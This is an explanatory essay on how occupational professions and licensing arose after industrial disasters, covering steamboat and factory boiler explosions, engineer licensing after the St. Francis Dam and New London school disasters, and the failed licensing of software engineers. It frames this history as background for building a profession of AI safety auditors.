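# How professions for AI safety and governance form after industry failures

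## What makes an occupation a profession, and what accidents have to do with it

A profession is an occupation with its own body of knowledge, controlled entry and the power to discipline its members. In 2026 Illinois passed a law that requires the largest developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to hire an independent third party for a yearly audit from 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). No recognised profession exists to perform those audits. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) described a field with no standardised practices and little agreement about what its practitioners are responsible for. Several older industries had a similar gap and filled it only after boilers burst, aircraft crashed or companies with false accounts collapsed.

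Medicine and law come closest to the full form of a profession. *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023) describes how such a profession works when it is backed by legislation. Practitioners must register with a regulatory body, which checks their education at entry (and often again later) and writes rules of conduct. If a member breaks the rules, the body, usually together with a court, can strike them off the register, which ends their practice. Anyone the practitioner has harmed can separately sue for negligence. In both proceedings, the practitioner must justify their decision to experts in the field rather than to lay people. Professional duties also outrank the employer's wishes. An in-house solicitor in effect has one client, their employer, but must still put independence and honesty ahead of that client's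 interests.

### Licences, certificates, registers and accreditation

Most occupations have only some of these features, and people don't always distinguish between them in everyday speech. Licensing is a legal rule that only people or firms approved by the state may do certain work. Certification is a statement by a body that a person, product or organisation meets a standard, and people may usually practise without it. Registration is a legal duty to be on a list before offering a service, often with no test of competence. Accreditation is approval of those who train, test or certify others.

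A haircut in an American city can involve all four. Barbers needed a licence in every state and the District of Columbia as of September 2020, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Occupational Licensing*. The other rows below describe typical arrangements, which vary by place.

| Control | What it covers at the barber's | Who can withdraw it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | The barber | The state's licensing board | The barber must stop cutting hair for pay |
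| Certification of a person | The barber's certificate in a colouring technique | The association or company that issued it | The barber carries on without the certificate |
| Certification of a product | The electric clippers | The testing laboratory whose mark they carry | The maker loses the mark, and perhaps some buyers |
| Registration | The shop, as a firm on the city's list | The city | The shop closes until the city lists it again |
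| Accreditation | The course at the barber school | The accrediting body | The course loses its standing; earlier graduates keep their licences |

The last two columns matter most when someone proposes "certified" inspectors or auditors. Losing a licence ends a career, whereas losing a voluntary certificate may have no consequences for its holder. The issuer may also have reasons not to withdraw certificates. *The Evolution of Professionalism as a Mode of Regulation* (Kirkpatrick, Aulakh and Muzio, 2021) reports that the Society for Human Resource Management, an association with 285,000 members, rolled back the internal firewall between its membership and certification businesses because the separation made it harder to adapt programmes and attract new members and income.

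Usage varies. Groves and her co-authors use "certification" for people and "accreditation" for organisations that carry out assurance, while Kirkpatrick and his co-authors describe licensing as a form of mandatory registration. Some jurisdictions restrict who may use a job title but not who may do the work, which NiFhaolain and her co-authors count as less than a full statutory profession.

A safety investigation looks for the causes of an accident in order to prevent the next one, and is kept separate from decisions about blame or liability. Suppose a barber's clippers give a customer a severe electric shock. A court would decide who pays, and the licensing board would decide whether the barber keeps the licence. A safety investigator would ask why the insulation failed and whether other clippers have the same fault. The investigator cannot revoke a certificate or licence, and relies on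 getting the evidence and publishing what it shows. A government can create that job by hiring a few people, so a country may have expert accident investigators without having a profession like that of doctors.

### Three accounts of how professions arise

In *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, the American sociologist Harold Wilensky (1964) studied the histories of eighteen occupations and found a typical order of events. People start doing the work full time, a training school opens, practitioners form an association, the state passes a licensing law, and a formal code of ethics follows. He attributed deviations from this order among newer occupations to struggles over power and status. His main conclusion was that very few occupations would ever reach the authority of the established professions.

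An occupation's claim to exclusive work depends partly on the kind of knowledge it has. If the knowledge is too general, lay people think they already have it, and if it is too narrow, someone can reduce it to a routine. The claim needs knowledge between these extremes, learned partly from books and partly under supervision. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1980), Wilensky called this his most original point and was surprised that readers had cited other parts of his article far more. His data on 490 professors, lawyers and engineers also showed that practitioners who look to the client for approval are harder for their colleagues to hold to professional norms. This is a difficulty for any inspector or auditor whose client is the firm under inspection.

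Although Wilensky's sequence was not a theory of disasters, it implies that an accident can bring the licensing law forward but cannot create a full-time workforce, a school and an association in the months while legislators are paying attention. One would therefore expect a profession to follow an accident only where these already existed. Elsewhere, a new law would assign a task for which hardly anyone had trained.

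In *The System of Professions* (1988), Andrew Abbott argued against studying occupations one at a time, because they compete for jurisdiction, meaning control over a kind of problem that they claim to diagnose and treat. They compete in the workplace, in public opinion and in law, and one occupation's gain is often another's loss. New technology or a new type of organisation can create work that nobody yet controls, and neighbouring occupations then move in. Applied to disasters, his argument suggests that occupations will compete to explain what went wrong. If the public blames a building's collapse on faulty calculations, engineers gain jurisdiction, but if it blames poor supervision, the work may go to government inspectors or lawyers. The winner may well be an old profession with a new specialism rather than a new profession.

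In *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977), Magali Sarfatti Larson argued that a profession was above all a closed market. Practitioners standardise training, restrict entry, and turn scarce knowledge into income and standing, which she called a professional project. On this view, an accident is an opportunity for a group that already wanted to close its market, because public fear makes restrictions on competition look like protection. Signs of this would be entry rules stricter than the hazard requires and exemptions for people already in the trade. Even a very bad accident would probably not lead to a profession if no organised group stood to gain from one.

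A single case can fit all of these accounts, but they differ on facts that can be checked in the historical record: whether schools and associations existed before the accident, which rival occupations claimed the work, and who gained from the rules that followed.

A simpler explanation is that states license dangerous work. NiFhaolain and her co-authors report that most jurisdictions, when they consider a new statutory profession, ask whether practitioners' conduct could harm the public. As evidence, they examined 69 of the 229 regulated professions listed for Ireland in a European Commission database, choosing those that must carry professional indemnity insurance, which pays claims from people harmed by a practitioner's mistakes. All 69 fell under health, safety or rights. The result is weaker than it looks because few occupations would fall outside such wide categories. "Rights" includes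 property rights, for example, and so covers auctioneers and letting agents. Danger also seems not to explain why some florists need a license. The Center for Growth and Opportunity notes that Louisiana is the only US state that licenses them, and their work is presumably no more dangerous there than in other states.

### What the American figures show

Kirkpatrick and his co-authors asked whether decades of free-market criticism had weakened professions in the United States. Drawing on directories, official statistics and earlier research, they found that associations, voluntary certification and licensing had all grown.

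| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Professional associations in one national directory | 5,557 (2004) | 6,700 (2017) |
| Voluntary certification programmes | 1,456 (2008) | 3,806 (2016) |
| Organisations offering certification | 786 (2008) | 1,768 (2016) |
| Programmes with accreditation from the National Commission for Certifying Agencies | 196 (2005) | 312 (2015) |
| Share of the workforce subject to licensing | 5% (1950) | over 32% (2012) |

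Kirkpatrick and colleagues warn that better record-keeping may explain part of the rise in certifications. Even so, the gap between the second row and the fourth is large. In 2015 the commission, which sets a high bar, had accredited 312 certification programmes, roughly a tenth of those in the United States.

Certificates also reach fewer people than the number of programmes suggests. In 2018 more than 43 million people held a certification or a licence, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Professional certifications and occupational licenses*. Kirkpatrick and his co-authors give the shares: 24.1% of the workforce held one or the other, and 21.8% held a licence. Subtraction leaves roughly 2.3% with a certificate and no licence. (The 32% in the table comes from a different researcher, who counted workers subject to licensing requirements and not workers who reported holding a licence.)

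Occupational licensing tends to persist once enacted. Over forty years, American states managed to remove it from an occupation only eight times, and some of those states later brought it back. Kirkpatrick and his co-authors attribute this persistence to the benefits for practitioners, governments and employers. Practitioners earn more. In 2018, full-time workers with a certification or licence had median weekly earnings 35% above those without, though the gap ranged from 68% in legal occupations to 5% in healthcare support, and this raw comparison cannot separate the effect of the credential from that of the education behind it. Governments get fee income and a cheap way to control standards. Employers get a signal of skill without paying to produce it.

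Much of this is what one would expect from Larson, and accidents play little part in it. But the figures describe how professional regulation spreads and lasts, and provide little evidence about how any one profession began. They also stop in 2018, before most of the present demand for AI auditors arose.

Harm does matter when legislators decide whether to license an occupation. Hemphill and Carpenter, cited by Kirkpatrick and his co-authors, argued that politicians choosing between no licence and a full licence tend to pick the full one in case an unlicensed practitioner hurts somebody, however remote the chance. Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025) build a similar idea into a model of American licensing laws since 1870, in which the decision to license depends on the possible benefit to public welfare and on the influence of professional associations. A plausible danger to consumers helps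 an association's case because people outside the trade then support the licence, or at least do not oppose it. A disaster can suddenly make the danger plausible, but somebody still has to ask for the licence.

### Focusing events

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible harm that moves a problem up the political agenda. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) established the idea in the study of policy. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines it more narrowly as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, concentrates that harm in a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Because of this timing, officials and companies lose the chance to settle among themselves what the problem is before anyone else hears of it.

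Reform needs more than attention. In Kingdon's account, policy changes when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood coincide, and the opportunity soon passes. An accident gets the problem recognised and may shift the mood, but the proposal usually comes from people who had already been working on it for years. Birkland's comparison of earthquakes with hurricanes fits this account. An established community of seismologists and engineers used each earthquake to press for research and safer building. There was no comparable group for hurricanes, and debate after them focused more on relief.

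A new rule is often the easiest response to an accident, since a legislature can tighten a standard and leave enforcement to existing inspectors. A new agency takes longer and costs more, but a government can set one up by statute and recruit its staff from existing occupations. Those employees answer to the agency, so they don't need their own association or the power to expel each other from the trade. Often the government does nothing, because the company promises repairs, the accident looks like one operator's carelessness, or public attention fades before anyone has drafted a response.

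A profession requires more than any of these. Schools need years to produce graduates, and there must be demand for those graduates from employers who will keep paying for the work after news coverage of the accident ends. A legal duty to use qualified people can create that demand, even without a disaster. The IAPP, which describes itself as the largest global association of privacy professionals, says its field was already growing quickly when regulators began requiring organisations to designate qualified people for compliance, and that demand then grew exponentially. The association has an obvious interest in saying so, but it also concedes that the supply of qualified people did not keep up. It says organisations were still catching up on compliance long after the European Union's data protection law took effect, and it put the remaining shortage at probably tens of thousands of workers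 worldwide.

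## Boiler explosions and the certified inspector

Exploding steamboat boilers led to the first federal safety law in the United States, in 1838. In 1919, state officials founded the body that still gives American boiler inspectors a common credential. John Burke's *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966) presents the early part of this history as progress, in which the unregulated system failed, the public protested, and better laws followed. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) checked that account against new figures for traffic and deaths and found it only partly right.

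### Steamboats and the first federal safety laws

Langlois and his co-authors cite an estimate that steamboat explosions killed about 3,270 Americans between 1816 and 1848. Most of the explosions happened at or near a dock. On early boats the main drive shaft powered the pump that fed water to the boilers, so the pump stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept the fire burning to save time on departure, so the water level fell and the fire heated the exposed iron until it weakened. Rivermen knew that low water in the boilers and explosions went together but did not know why. Steamboat engineers had served apprenticeships as short as three months.

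Congress reacted to one disaster at a time. The *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour in 1824 and killed 13 people, which led to a House bill on high-pressure boilers that did not pass. When an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 near Memphis in 1830, the House told the Treasury to investigate. The Treasury secretary gave money to the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts. Historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research.

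From 1831 to 1836, a team under the scientist Alexander Dallas Bache ran experiments that included blowing up boilers in a quarry. The team disproved the common belief that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen then exploded. They also showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure, and that injecting water into very hot steam lowered the pressure. Few people on the rivers saw these findings, because the Institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report. The findings circulated widely in 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents included long extracts in a report with a print run of 10,000.

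After the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing 151 people, the House finally passed a law. Under the U.S. Congress's *An Act to provide for the better security of the lives* of passengers, a federal judge appointed inspectors, but the boat's owner called them in and paid each one $5 per inspection. The act gave no criteria for passing a boiler. Langlois and his co-authors describe the inspections as often perfunctory when they were not fraudulent. The act also relied on the courts by treating an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. But few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages.

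According to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*, seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the U.S. Congress replaced the inspection system for passenger steamers.

| | 1838 act | 1852 act |
|---|---|---|
| Who appointed local inspectors | A federal judge, when an owner applied | The customs collector, a supervising inspector and a federal judge, with the Treasury's approval |
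| How inspectors earned their money | $5 from the owner for each inspection | A salary of $200 to $2,000 a year, depending on the district |
| Test of the boiler | None specified | A yearly water-pressure test, at 1.5 times working pressure for high-pressure boilers |
| Engineers | Owners had to employ "skilful" ones | Inspectors examined them and licensed them for one year at a time |
| Suspected misconduct by an engineer | A matter for the criminal courts | Inspectors could also question witnesses under oath and revoke the licence |

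Owners still paid for inspection under the new act, at $20 to $35 a year depending on the boat's size, but the money went to the Treasury. An inspector who accepted any other payment lost his office and risked prison. Inspectors could not examine a boat in which they or their business associates had an interest. Customs collectors had to circulate the names of engineers whom the inspectors had rejected or struck off, which made it harder for a bad engineer to start again in another port.

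For the pressure test, the inspector filled the boiler with cold water and pumped in more until the pressure was well above the highest it would reach in service. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or split without the violence of a steam explosion.

Steamboat owners and other businessmen pushed for the licensing of steamboat engineers, so it does not fit Larson's idea of a trade closing its own market. Langlois and his co-authors suggest that owners may have wanted to pass on the cost of selecting and training engineers, or to stop competitors from hiring unqualified ones. Licensing also came before the schools and associations that usually came first in Wilensky's sequence. It gave the government power over engineers, who did not always welcome how the government used it. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes their revolt against a safety device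 that the Treasury had introduced.

### Did the 1852 act save lives?

On the western rivers, deaths from boiler explosions fell by about half in the eight years after the act, although traffic rose by more than 70%. The totals below are the yearly rates from Langlois and colleagues multiplied by their traffic estimates.

| Western rivers | 1845–1852 | 1853–1860 |
|---|---|---|
| Person-miles travelled | 12.0 billion | 20.8 billion |
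| Boiler explosions | 103 | 47 |
| Deaths from explosions | 1,191 | 578 |
| Deaths per 100 million person-miles | 9.9 | 2.8 |

A wider measure shows a smaller improvement. The Waterways Journal's *Subchapter M Is the Latest in a Series of Marine Regulatory Systems* (2018) puts steamboat fatalities in the eight years after the act at 65% of the earlier total, without adjusting for the growth in traffic.

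Some of the fall would have happened anyway. Explosions per mile had been declining since the 1820s, long before any federal law. Around 1850 boat owners were adopting the "doctor pump", which kept feeding water to the boiler while the boat was docked. Glass gauges made the water level easier to see, and wrought iron was replacing cast iron in the ends of boilers. Owners were also holding larger shares of each boat, which gave them more reason to supervise its crew.

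To separate the law's effect from these trends, Langlois and his co-authors fitted a statistical model to the years 1825 to 1860 that allowed for the long-term trend, the age of the fleet and crowding on board. The 1838 act had no detectable effect. The 1852 act coincided with a sharp drop below the trend, and the drop was less clear when they moved the starting date to other years. They also projected what the rate of explosions would have been if the earlier pattern had continued. Multiplied by actual traffic, the projected rate gives about 131 explosions in 1853–1860, compared with the 47 that occurred. The projected rate was more than four times the actual rate in 1853, but only 1.7 times by 1860.

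This is fairly good evidence that the act helped, although this kind of model cannot rule out the effect of something else that changed in the same year. The effects of the law and the technology are also hard to separate. The act required a reliable supply of water "whether such vessel is in motion or not", which the doctor pump provided, and it required steam gauges, which inventors then patented in large numbers. I therefore see the new equipment partly as a way the law worked and only partly as a rival explanation.

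Contemporaries disagreed about enforcement. One of the law's advocates claimed in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* that no passenger had died on the Mississippi and its tributaries in the first seven months. Another article, *Steamboat Inspectors*, complained that inspectors in its own district were too easy on owners and that most boats there still did not meet the requirements. The act exempted ferries, tugs and small canal steamers, although the U.S. Congress's *Title 52 Steam Vessels* later included provisions for ferries, tugs and freight boats, and licences for captains and mates.

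### An insurer that inspects

None of this applied on land. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers in Cities* described hundreds of high-pressure boilers in the cellars of city workshops, and complained that the authorities had done nothing even after one exploded and killed many people. According to HSB, as the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company is now known, factory owners assumed that their boilers would sometimes explode and kill a worker or two.

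The company grew out of a discussion club that young businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, formed in 1857. They founded the company in 1866 to sell insurance and inspection together. When a factory owner bought a policy, the company sent its own inspector to examine the boiler. If he missed a dangerous fault and the boiler exploded, the company paid for the damage. The inspector of 1838, by contrast, had earned his $5 whether or not the boiler was sound, and the owner who paid him wanted a certificate.

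The business involved a lot of routine work. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* reported that in one February, Hartford's inspectors made 180 visits and examined 332 boilers. They went inside 84 of the boilers and tested 18 under water pressure.

An insurer will pay for inspection only if it prevents enough claims. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company insures 1,000 boilers and that each explosion costs it $10,000. Without inspection, one boiler in 200 explodes each year, so the company expects five explosions and $50,000 in claims. Yearly inspections cost $20 per boiler, or $20,000 in total, and prevent three of the five explosions. The company saves $30,000 in claims and ends up $10,000 better off. In general, inspection pays for itself when:

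*chance of an explosion × share of explosions prevented × insurer's loss per explosion > cost of an inspection*

In the example, the left side is 0.005 × 0.6 × $10,000, or $30 per boiler, which is more than the $20 cost of inspection. If only one boiler in 500 exploded each year, the left side would fall to $12, and the company would do better to stop inspecting and pay the claims.

Suppose that each explosion also does $40,000 of harm to workers and neighbours whom the policy does not cover. Even at the lower rate of explosions, an inspection would then prevent $60 of harm on average, three times its cost. The insurer would still have no financial reason to inspect, so someone else would have to require the inspection or pay for it.

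### Brockton and the boiler code

At 7:50 a.m. on 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at the R.B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. Part of the building collapsed and caught fire, and 58 people died. *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (2010) transcribes the report that the insurer, Hartford Steam Boiler, published the following month in its journal, *The Locomotive*. According to the report, the boiler was a spare that had apparently stood idle since its last inspection, and the factory had fired it up only the day before the explosion. This casts doubt on City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018), which blames an "over-worked" boiler.

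Hartford's inspector had examined the inside of the boiler on 28 December 1904 and pronounced it perfectly safe. The boiler's plates were joined with riveted lap seams, in which one plate overlaps the next. A crack can start on the hidden surface between the plates and spread far along the seam before it breaks through. Until then it does not leak, and an inspector cannot see it from either side. Hartford concluded that such a crack had caused the explosion and that its inspector probably could not have found it.

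The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the evidence at the inquest supported it. Two state inspectors agreed with three insurance inspectors that no known test could reveal such a crack. A plug designed to melt when the water ran low was still intact, which counted against the usual explanation that a careless engineer had let the water run low. The district attorney found nobody criminally responsible and laid the moral blame on whoever had invented the lap-seam boiler. Inspectors had known about the danger for years. An article in *American Machinist* about a Hartford inspector killed in an explosion reprinted a warning about hidden cracks that *The Locomotive* had already published twice.

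Massachusetts needed rules about how to build boilers, because more frequent inspection would not have solved this problem. It could draw on standards that Hartford had written in 1888 and the boiler makers' association had adopted a year later. Even so, manufacturers objected to "needless government interference", according to J.F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (2015). A second factory boiler exploded in December 1906, in Lynn, Massachusetts. *The Lynn Boiler Explosion Dec. 6, 1906* (2012), a post on a railway-preservation forum, describes public alarm so great that the governor raised boiler safety in his annual address.

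The state passed its law in 1907. A five-man Board of Boiler Rules wrote the technical requirements, which the state published in 1908, according to *140 Years and Counting* by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). The first version was short. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* mentions limits on pressure and requirements for plugs and rivets. Builders now had to meet public rules before a boiler went into service, so safety no longer depended entirely on inspectors finding faults later.

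Massachusetts rules applied only in Massachusetts. Other states wrote their own, and a manufacturer who sold across the country had to satisfy all of them. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* quotes a campaigner for uniform laws who said he had seen a boiler with 22 different stamps on it.

This burden helps explain why some manufacturers came to want a common standard. According to Invention & Technology, ASME's president, Edward Meier, who also ran a boiler company, proposed one in 1911. A former member of the Massachusetts board chaired the committee that wrote the code. Its members included professors, boiler makers, a steel producer and an insurance engineer. The 1914 edition came out in 1915 and filled 114 small pages. ASME could not compel anyone to follow it, but states gave it legal force by writing it into their own rules, and they did the same with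 later editions. The Massachusetts Board of Boiler Rules' *Regulation Filing and Publication*, for example, adopts the 1998 edition for power boilers by reference.

The states could now share a code, but they still had different requirements for boiler inspectors. In June 1919 Carl Myers, Ohio's chief boiler inspector, began planning a body to set uniform qualifications. That December he and six other chief inspectors founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. Myers summed up its aims as "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". An inspector who met its requirements received a commission, a credential meant for use in every state. By 1924, according to Brennan, 338 inspectors held commissions and 20,000 boilers carried the Board's stamp.

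The commission is a certification that matters in practice because states and employers rely on it. Candidates must pass an examination and meet education, experience and employment requirements, according to the National Board. The Board does not inspect boilers itself. Boiler Connection's trade guide *What the National Board Is* explains that commissioned inspectors work for insurers, for states or independently. Inspectors have specialised knowledge and entry to the occupation is controlled, but state chief inspectors created the credential. This makes boiler inspection look more like a certified occupation than a self-governing profession such as medicine.

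### Why insurers could police boilers

Insurers also supported the testing of products before sale. In 1894 an insurance investigator opened a laboratory in Chicago, later called Underwriters Laboratories, to test electrical goods, which were causing fires. James and Chase Malackowski, who founded an AI assurance company, write in The Korea Times that the laboratory's founding premise was that a manufacturer's assurance about its own product is not evidence. They argue that a new technology always leads first to a way of measuring it, then to a profession, and only then to a market that trusts the measurement. Boilers did not follow that order, since Hartford was selling insurance based on its inspections 53 years before the National Board existed.

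It could do so partly because boiler strength is measurable. Two inspectors who test the same boiler at 165 pounds per square inch should get the same result. The Brockton explosion exposed a fault that the available tests could not find, but engineers understood the physical cause and could change the design.

Explosions were also common enough that an insurer could compare many of them with its inspection records, see whether its methods worked, and adjust its prices and standards. With only one explosion in a generation, it would have had to guess. HSB puts the rate in the 1850s at almost one every four days, and its own data show 365 in 1897. The rise does not mean that inspection had failed, since industry was using far more boilers by then.

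Most importantly, the inspector's employer, Hartford, lost money when he was wrong. That gave it a reason to hire competent people and to refuse bad boilers, even when the customer would have preferred approval. But this incentive was limited because an insurer's loss stops at the sum insured, and the workers who died at Brockton had no say in that sum.

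## Dam and school disasters, the licensed engineer, and why software stayed unlicensed

Wyoming passed the first American law to license engineers in 1907, and no disaster prompted it. Anyone who wanted to use the state's water for irrigation had to file an application with a map of the streams, canals and reservoirs involved. According to McGuirt (2007), in *The Professional Engineering Century*, Clarence Johnston, who became state engineer in 1903, found that lawyers, notaries and other untrained people were drawing many of these maps. Their mistakes made it hard for his staff to supervise water distribution. Johnston and several colleagues wrote a bill that required people who offered engineering or surveying to the public to register with a state board of examiners. People who had profited from the lack of standards resisted the bill, but it passed, and Johnston later described "a most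 astonishing change" in the maps within a few months.

*Catalysts for Regulation and Licensure in Engineering in the United States* (Luna, 2020) says mining permits triggered the law. Water speculators who called themselves engineers are a more likely cause, since *The Influence of Licensing Engineers on Their Labor Market* (Hur, Kleiner and Wang, 2018) also traces the law to them.

The demand for the law therefore came from an official who had to rely on other people's surveys. Engineers were less keen at first. The American Society of Civil Engineers supported the Wyoming bill but otherwise resisted state licensing until 1910, when it published a model law. According to Hur and her co-authors, civil engineering associations came to support licensing because they wanted control over which parts of their work the states regulated, and because medicine and law had already accepted it. Most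 employers opposed strict rules. They were willing to accept licensing if they could keep hiring unlicensed people for most tasks, and this condition later did more than any disaster to determine who needs a licence.

### Two disasters and two state laws

Licensing spread steadily for forty years. The table combines figures from McGuirt, Luna and *Professional Regulation*, a history by the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed engineers.

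| Year | States with a licensing law or board for engineers | What happened that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1907 | 1 | Wyoming passed its law |
| 1920 | 10 | State boards began to form a national council |
| 1932 | 29 | The council adopted its own model law |
| 1937 | 40, before Texas | A school exploded in New London, Texas |
| 1947 | 48 | Montana became the last state to pass a law |

Luna counts only two states in which a disaster was the catalyst, California and Texas.

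The St. Francis Dam, north of Los Angeles, failed just before midnight on 12 March 1928, in its second year of use. The flood was 140 feet deep at first and travelled about 52 miles to the ocean. Rogers, in *The 1928 St. Francis Dam Failure*, gives an official toll of 432, which left out an unknown number of Mexican farm workers. The city's water department designed the dam under its chief engineer, William Mulholland, who had taught himself engineering by reading. Edgar Bayley, who drew up the plans, had a law degree. Mulholland's staff did all the calculations, and nobody outside the department checked them.

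At the time, California did not register engineers, and it exempted cities from outside review of their dams. According to Water Power Magazine, the legislature then gave the state authority to review every non-federal dam, and in 1929 it created a registration board for civil engineers.

The review of dams probably addressed the causes of this failure more directly than the licence did. One of the main design faults was a failure to account properly for uplift, the pressure of water beneath a dam, which partly floats the structure and so reduces the weight holding it in place. Engineers were still arguing about uplift in the 1920s, and according to one textbook that Mulholland's staff consulted, designers could ignore it altogether. Rogers considers many of the dam's deficiencies typical of non-federal masonry dams of the period. An engineer who had passed an examination based on those textbooks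 could have made the same mistake. The dam also stood on unrecognised ancient landslides, which were a problem for a geologist.

McGuirt and Luna mention no California licensing bill from before the failure. But legislators could draw on a model law that had existed since 1910 and on the laws other states had been passing for two decades.

Texas engineers were campaigning for a licensing law before the New London school explosion. They founded the Texas Society of Professional Engineers in May 1936, and by its own account the society made a strong effort to get a bill into the 1937 legislature. On 18 March 1937, leaking gas exploded under the school and killed nearly 300 pupils and teachers. The governor signed the licensing act on 28 May, 71 days later. According to SNAC's archival catalogue entry *Texas. Board of Professional Engineers*, the public demanded registration of engineers because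 people believed that poor engineering was partly to blame. The act began as Senate Bill 74, and its low number suggests that a senator filed it early in the session, possibly before the explosion.

Texas also passed a law requiring gas suppliers to add thiols, strong-smelling chemicals, so that people could notice a leak. As in California, a specific technical rule dealt with the known hazard, while the licence was a general measure that engineers had already wanted. Luna believes the disasters made both licensing acts pass much faster than elsewhere, where debate could last more than four years. Forty states already licensed engineers, so Texas would probably have followed soon even without the explosion.

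### How the licence works

A candidate for a licence normally takes four steps, which McGuirt describes as they stood in 2007: an engineering degree, an eight-hour examination in the fundamentals, four years of increasingly responsible work, and a second eight-hour examination in a branch of engineering. The state then allows the engineer to submit plans to public authorities, work as a consultant and take charge of engineering work. Licensed engineers sign the drawings they are responsible for and mark them with a personal seal. If the design later fails, the seal identifies the engineer who must answer for it in court and before the state board.

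It took decades to assemble all this. In 1920 no state board accepted another state's licence, and boiler makers had the same problem with their stamps. Some early examinations tested logic more than engineering, and others mostly tested whether candidates had memorised complicated equations. A national examination in the fundamentals began in 1965 and a professional one followed in 1966. Every board used both by 1984, though not every board required them. Texas required no examination for a licence until September 1992, 55 years after New London, according to the history published by the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors. Until then the board judged applicants on education and experience, and some Texas engineers could not get licences in other states as a result.

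The board's disciplinary powers also grew slowly. In 1965 the legislature let it suspend or revoke a licence for any violation of the act and made it easier to obtain court orders against unlicensed practice. The board gained the power to issue reprimands in 1981, to summon witnesses in 1993, and to impose fines and accept anonymous complaints in 1997. It could not suspend an engineer immediately when there was an imminent threat to the public until 2013.

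The best-known example of such discipline followed the collapse of two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri. On 17 July 1981 they fell onto a crowded dance in the lobby and killed 114 people. In the original design, long steel rods ran from the roof through the upper walkway to the lower one, so each walkway put only its own weight on the rods. The steel fabricator proposed replacing each long rod with two shorter ones, one to hold the upper walkway and one to hang the lower walkway from the upper.

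If two people hang from a rope and both grip it, each person's hands support one body, but if the lower person holds the other's legs instead, the upper person's hands must support two. The change doubled the load on the connections under the upper walkway in the same way. The engineering firm approved the fabricator's drawings without calculating whether the connections could bear that load.

Prosecutors brought no criminal charges, but Missouri's licensing board filed a complaint against the project engineer, Daniel Duncan, and the firm's head, Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the structural drawings. The two engineers argued that engineers customarily left the design of such connections to the fabricator. An administrative judge rejected this argument and found them guilty of gross negligence in 1985. The board revoked their licences, and a state appeals court upheld its decision in 1988.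 The case established that an engineer who seals a design remains responsible for the parts that others work out.

### The industrial exemption

Most American engineers never face such a board. In 1965 the Texas legislature exempted employees of private industry from licensing, mainly because industry considered the requirement too restrictive. Design World describes a similar "industrial exemption" in every state whose law its writer knew. NSPE says federal engineers are generally outside state licensing too, though the Army Corps of Engineers requires a licence for its more senior posts.

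The effect varies by specialty, as these figures from Hur and colleagues show.

| Branch of engineering | Licensed, 1995 | Licensed, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil | 44% | 31% |
| Electrical | 9% | 9% |
| Industrial | 8% | 9% |

The figures for the two years come from different sources, so differences in counting may explain part of the fall among civil engineers. McGuirt put the number of licensed engineers across all branches in 2007 at nearly 450,000, about a third of working engineers.

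There is a reasonable case for treating a factory differently from a bridge. A manufacturer can break prototypes before it sells a product, and can recall or redesign the product if customers report a fault. A bridge is usually built once, and the public starts using it straight away. Manufacturers also have to pay for defects, so they have a reason to check their engineers' work. These arguments are weaker when one failure can kill many people or cause damage that is hard to reverse. NSPE opposes the exemption. It cites the 2010 explosion of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where the law required no licensed engineers, and the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, after non-engineers overruled engineering judgement. But NSPE's members would gain from wider licensing requirements, and neither example proves that licensed engineers would have prevented the accident.

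The exemption also limits what engineers can gain by closing their market, which Larson saw as the reason professions form. Hur and her co-authors compared engineers' earnings across states from 2001 to 2012. Engineers earned about 2% more in the states with the strictest licensing rules, but the gap was below 1% and not statistically significant after controls for education, experience and other differences. They suggest that competition from many unlicensed engineers keeps wages down. Their data include the state where each engineer worked but not whether the engineer held a licence, so they may have missed a benefit to licence holders.

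### The attempt to license software engineers

Texas tried to extend the licence to software in 1998, when its board recognised software engineering as a branch of the profession. No examination in the subject existed, but experienced applicants could be licensed under a waiver that the legislature had authorised the year before.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computing researchers and practitioners, came out against licensing in 1999. It had been working with the computer society of the IEEE, the electrical engineers' association, to establish software engineering as a profession, but withdrew from their joint committee in 2000. The ACM objected mainly that nobody could yet identify a body of knowledge whose mastery would show that a person could write reliable software, so a licence would give the public an assurance that the field could not back up.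 It also thought the existing engineering examinations, which covered subjects such as thermodynamics, were a poor test of programmers.

Supporters of licensing went ahead without the ACM. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reports that NSPE, two IEEE bodies and the Texas board developed a national examination. NCEES, the national council of state boards, first offered it in 2013. According to NCEES, 81 candidates took it in the first five sittings. For the sixth, in April 2018, 19 people registered. The council's rules required a review of any examination with fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings, and it dropped this one after April 2019.

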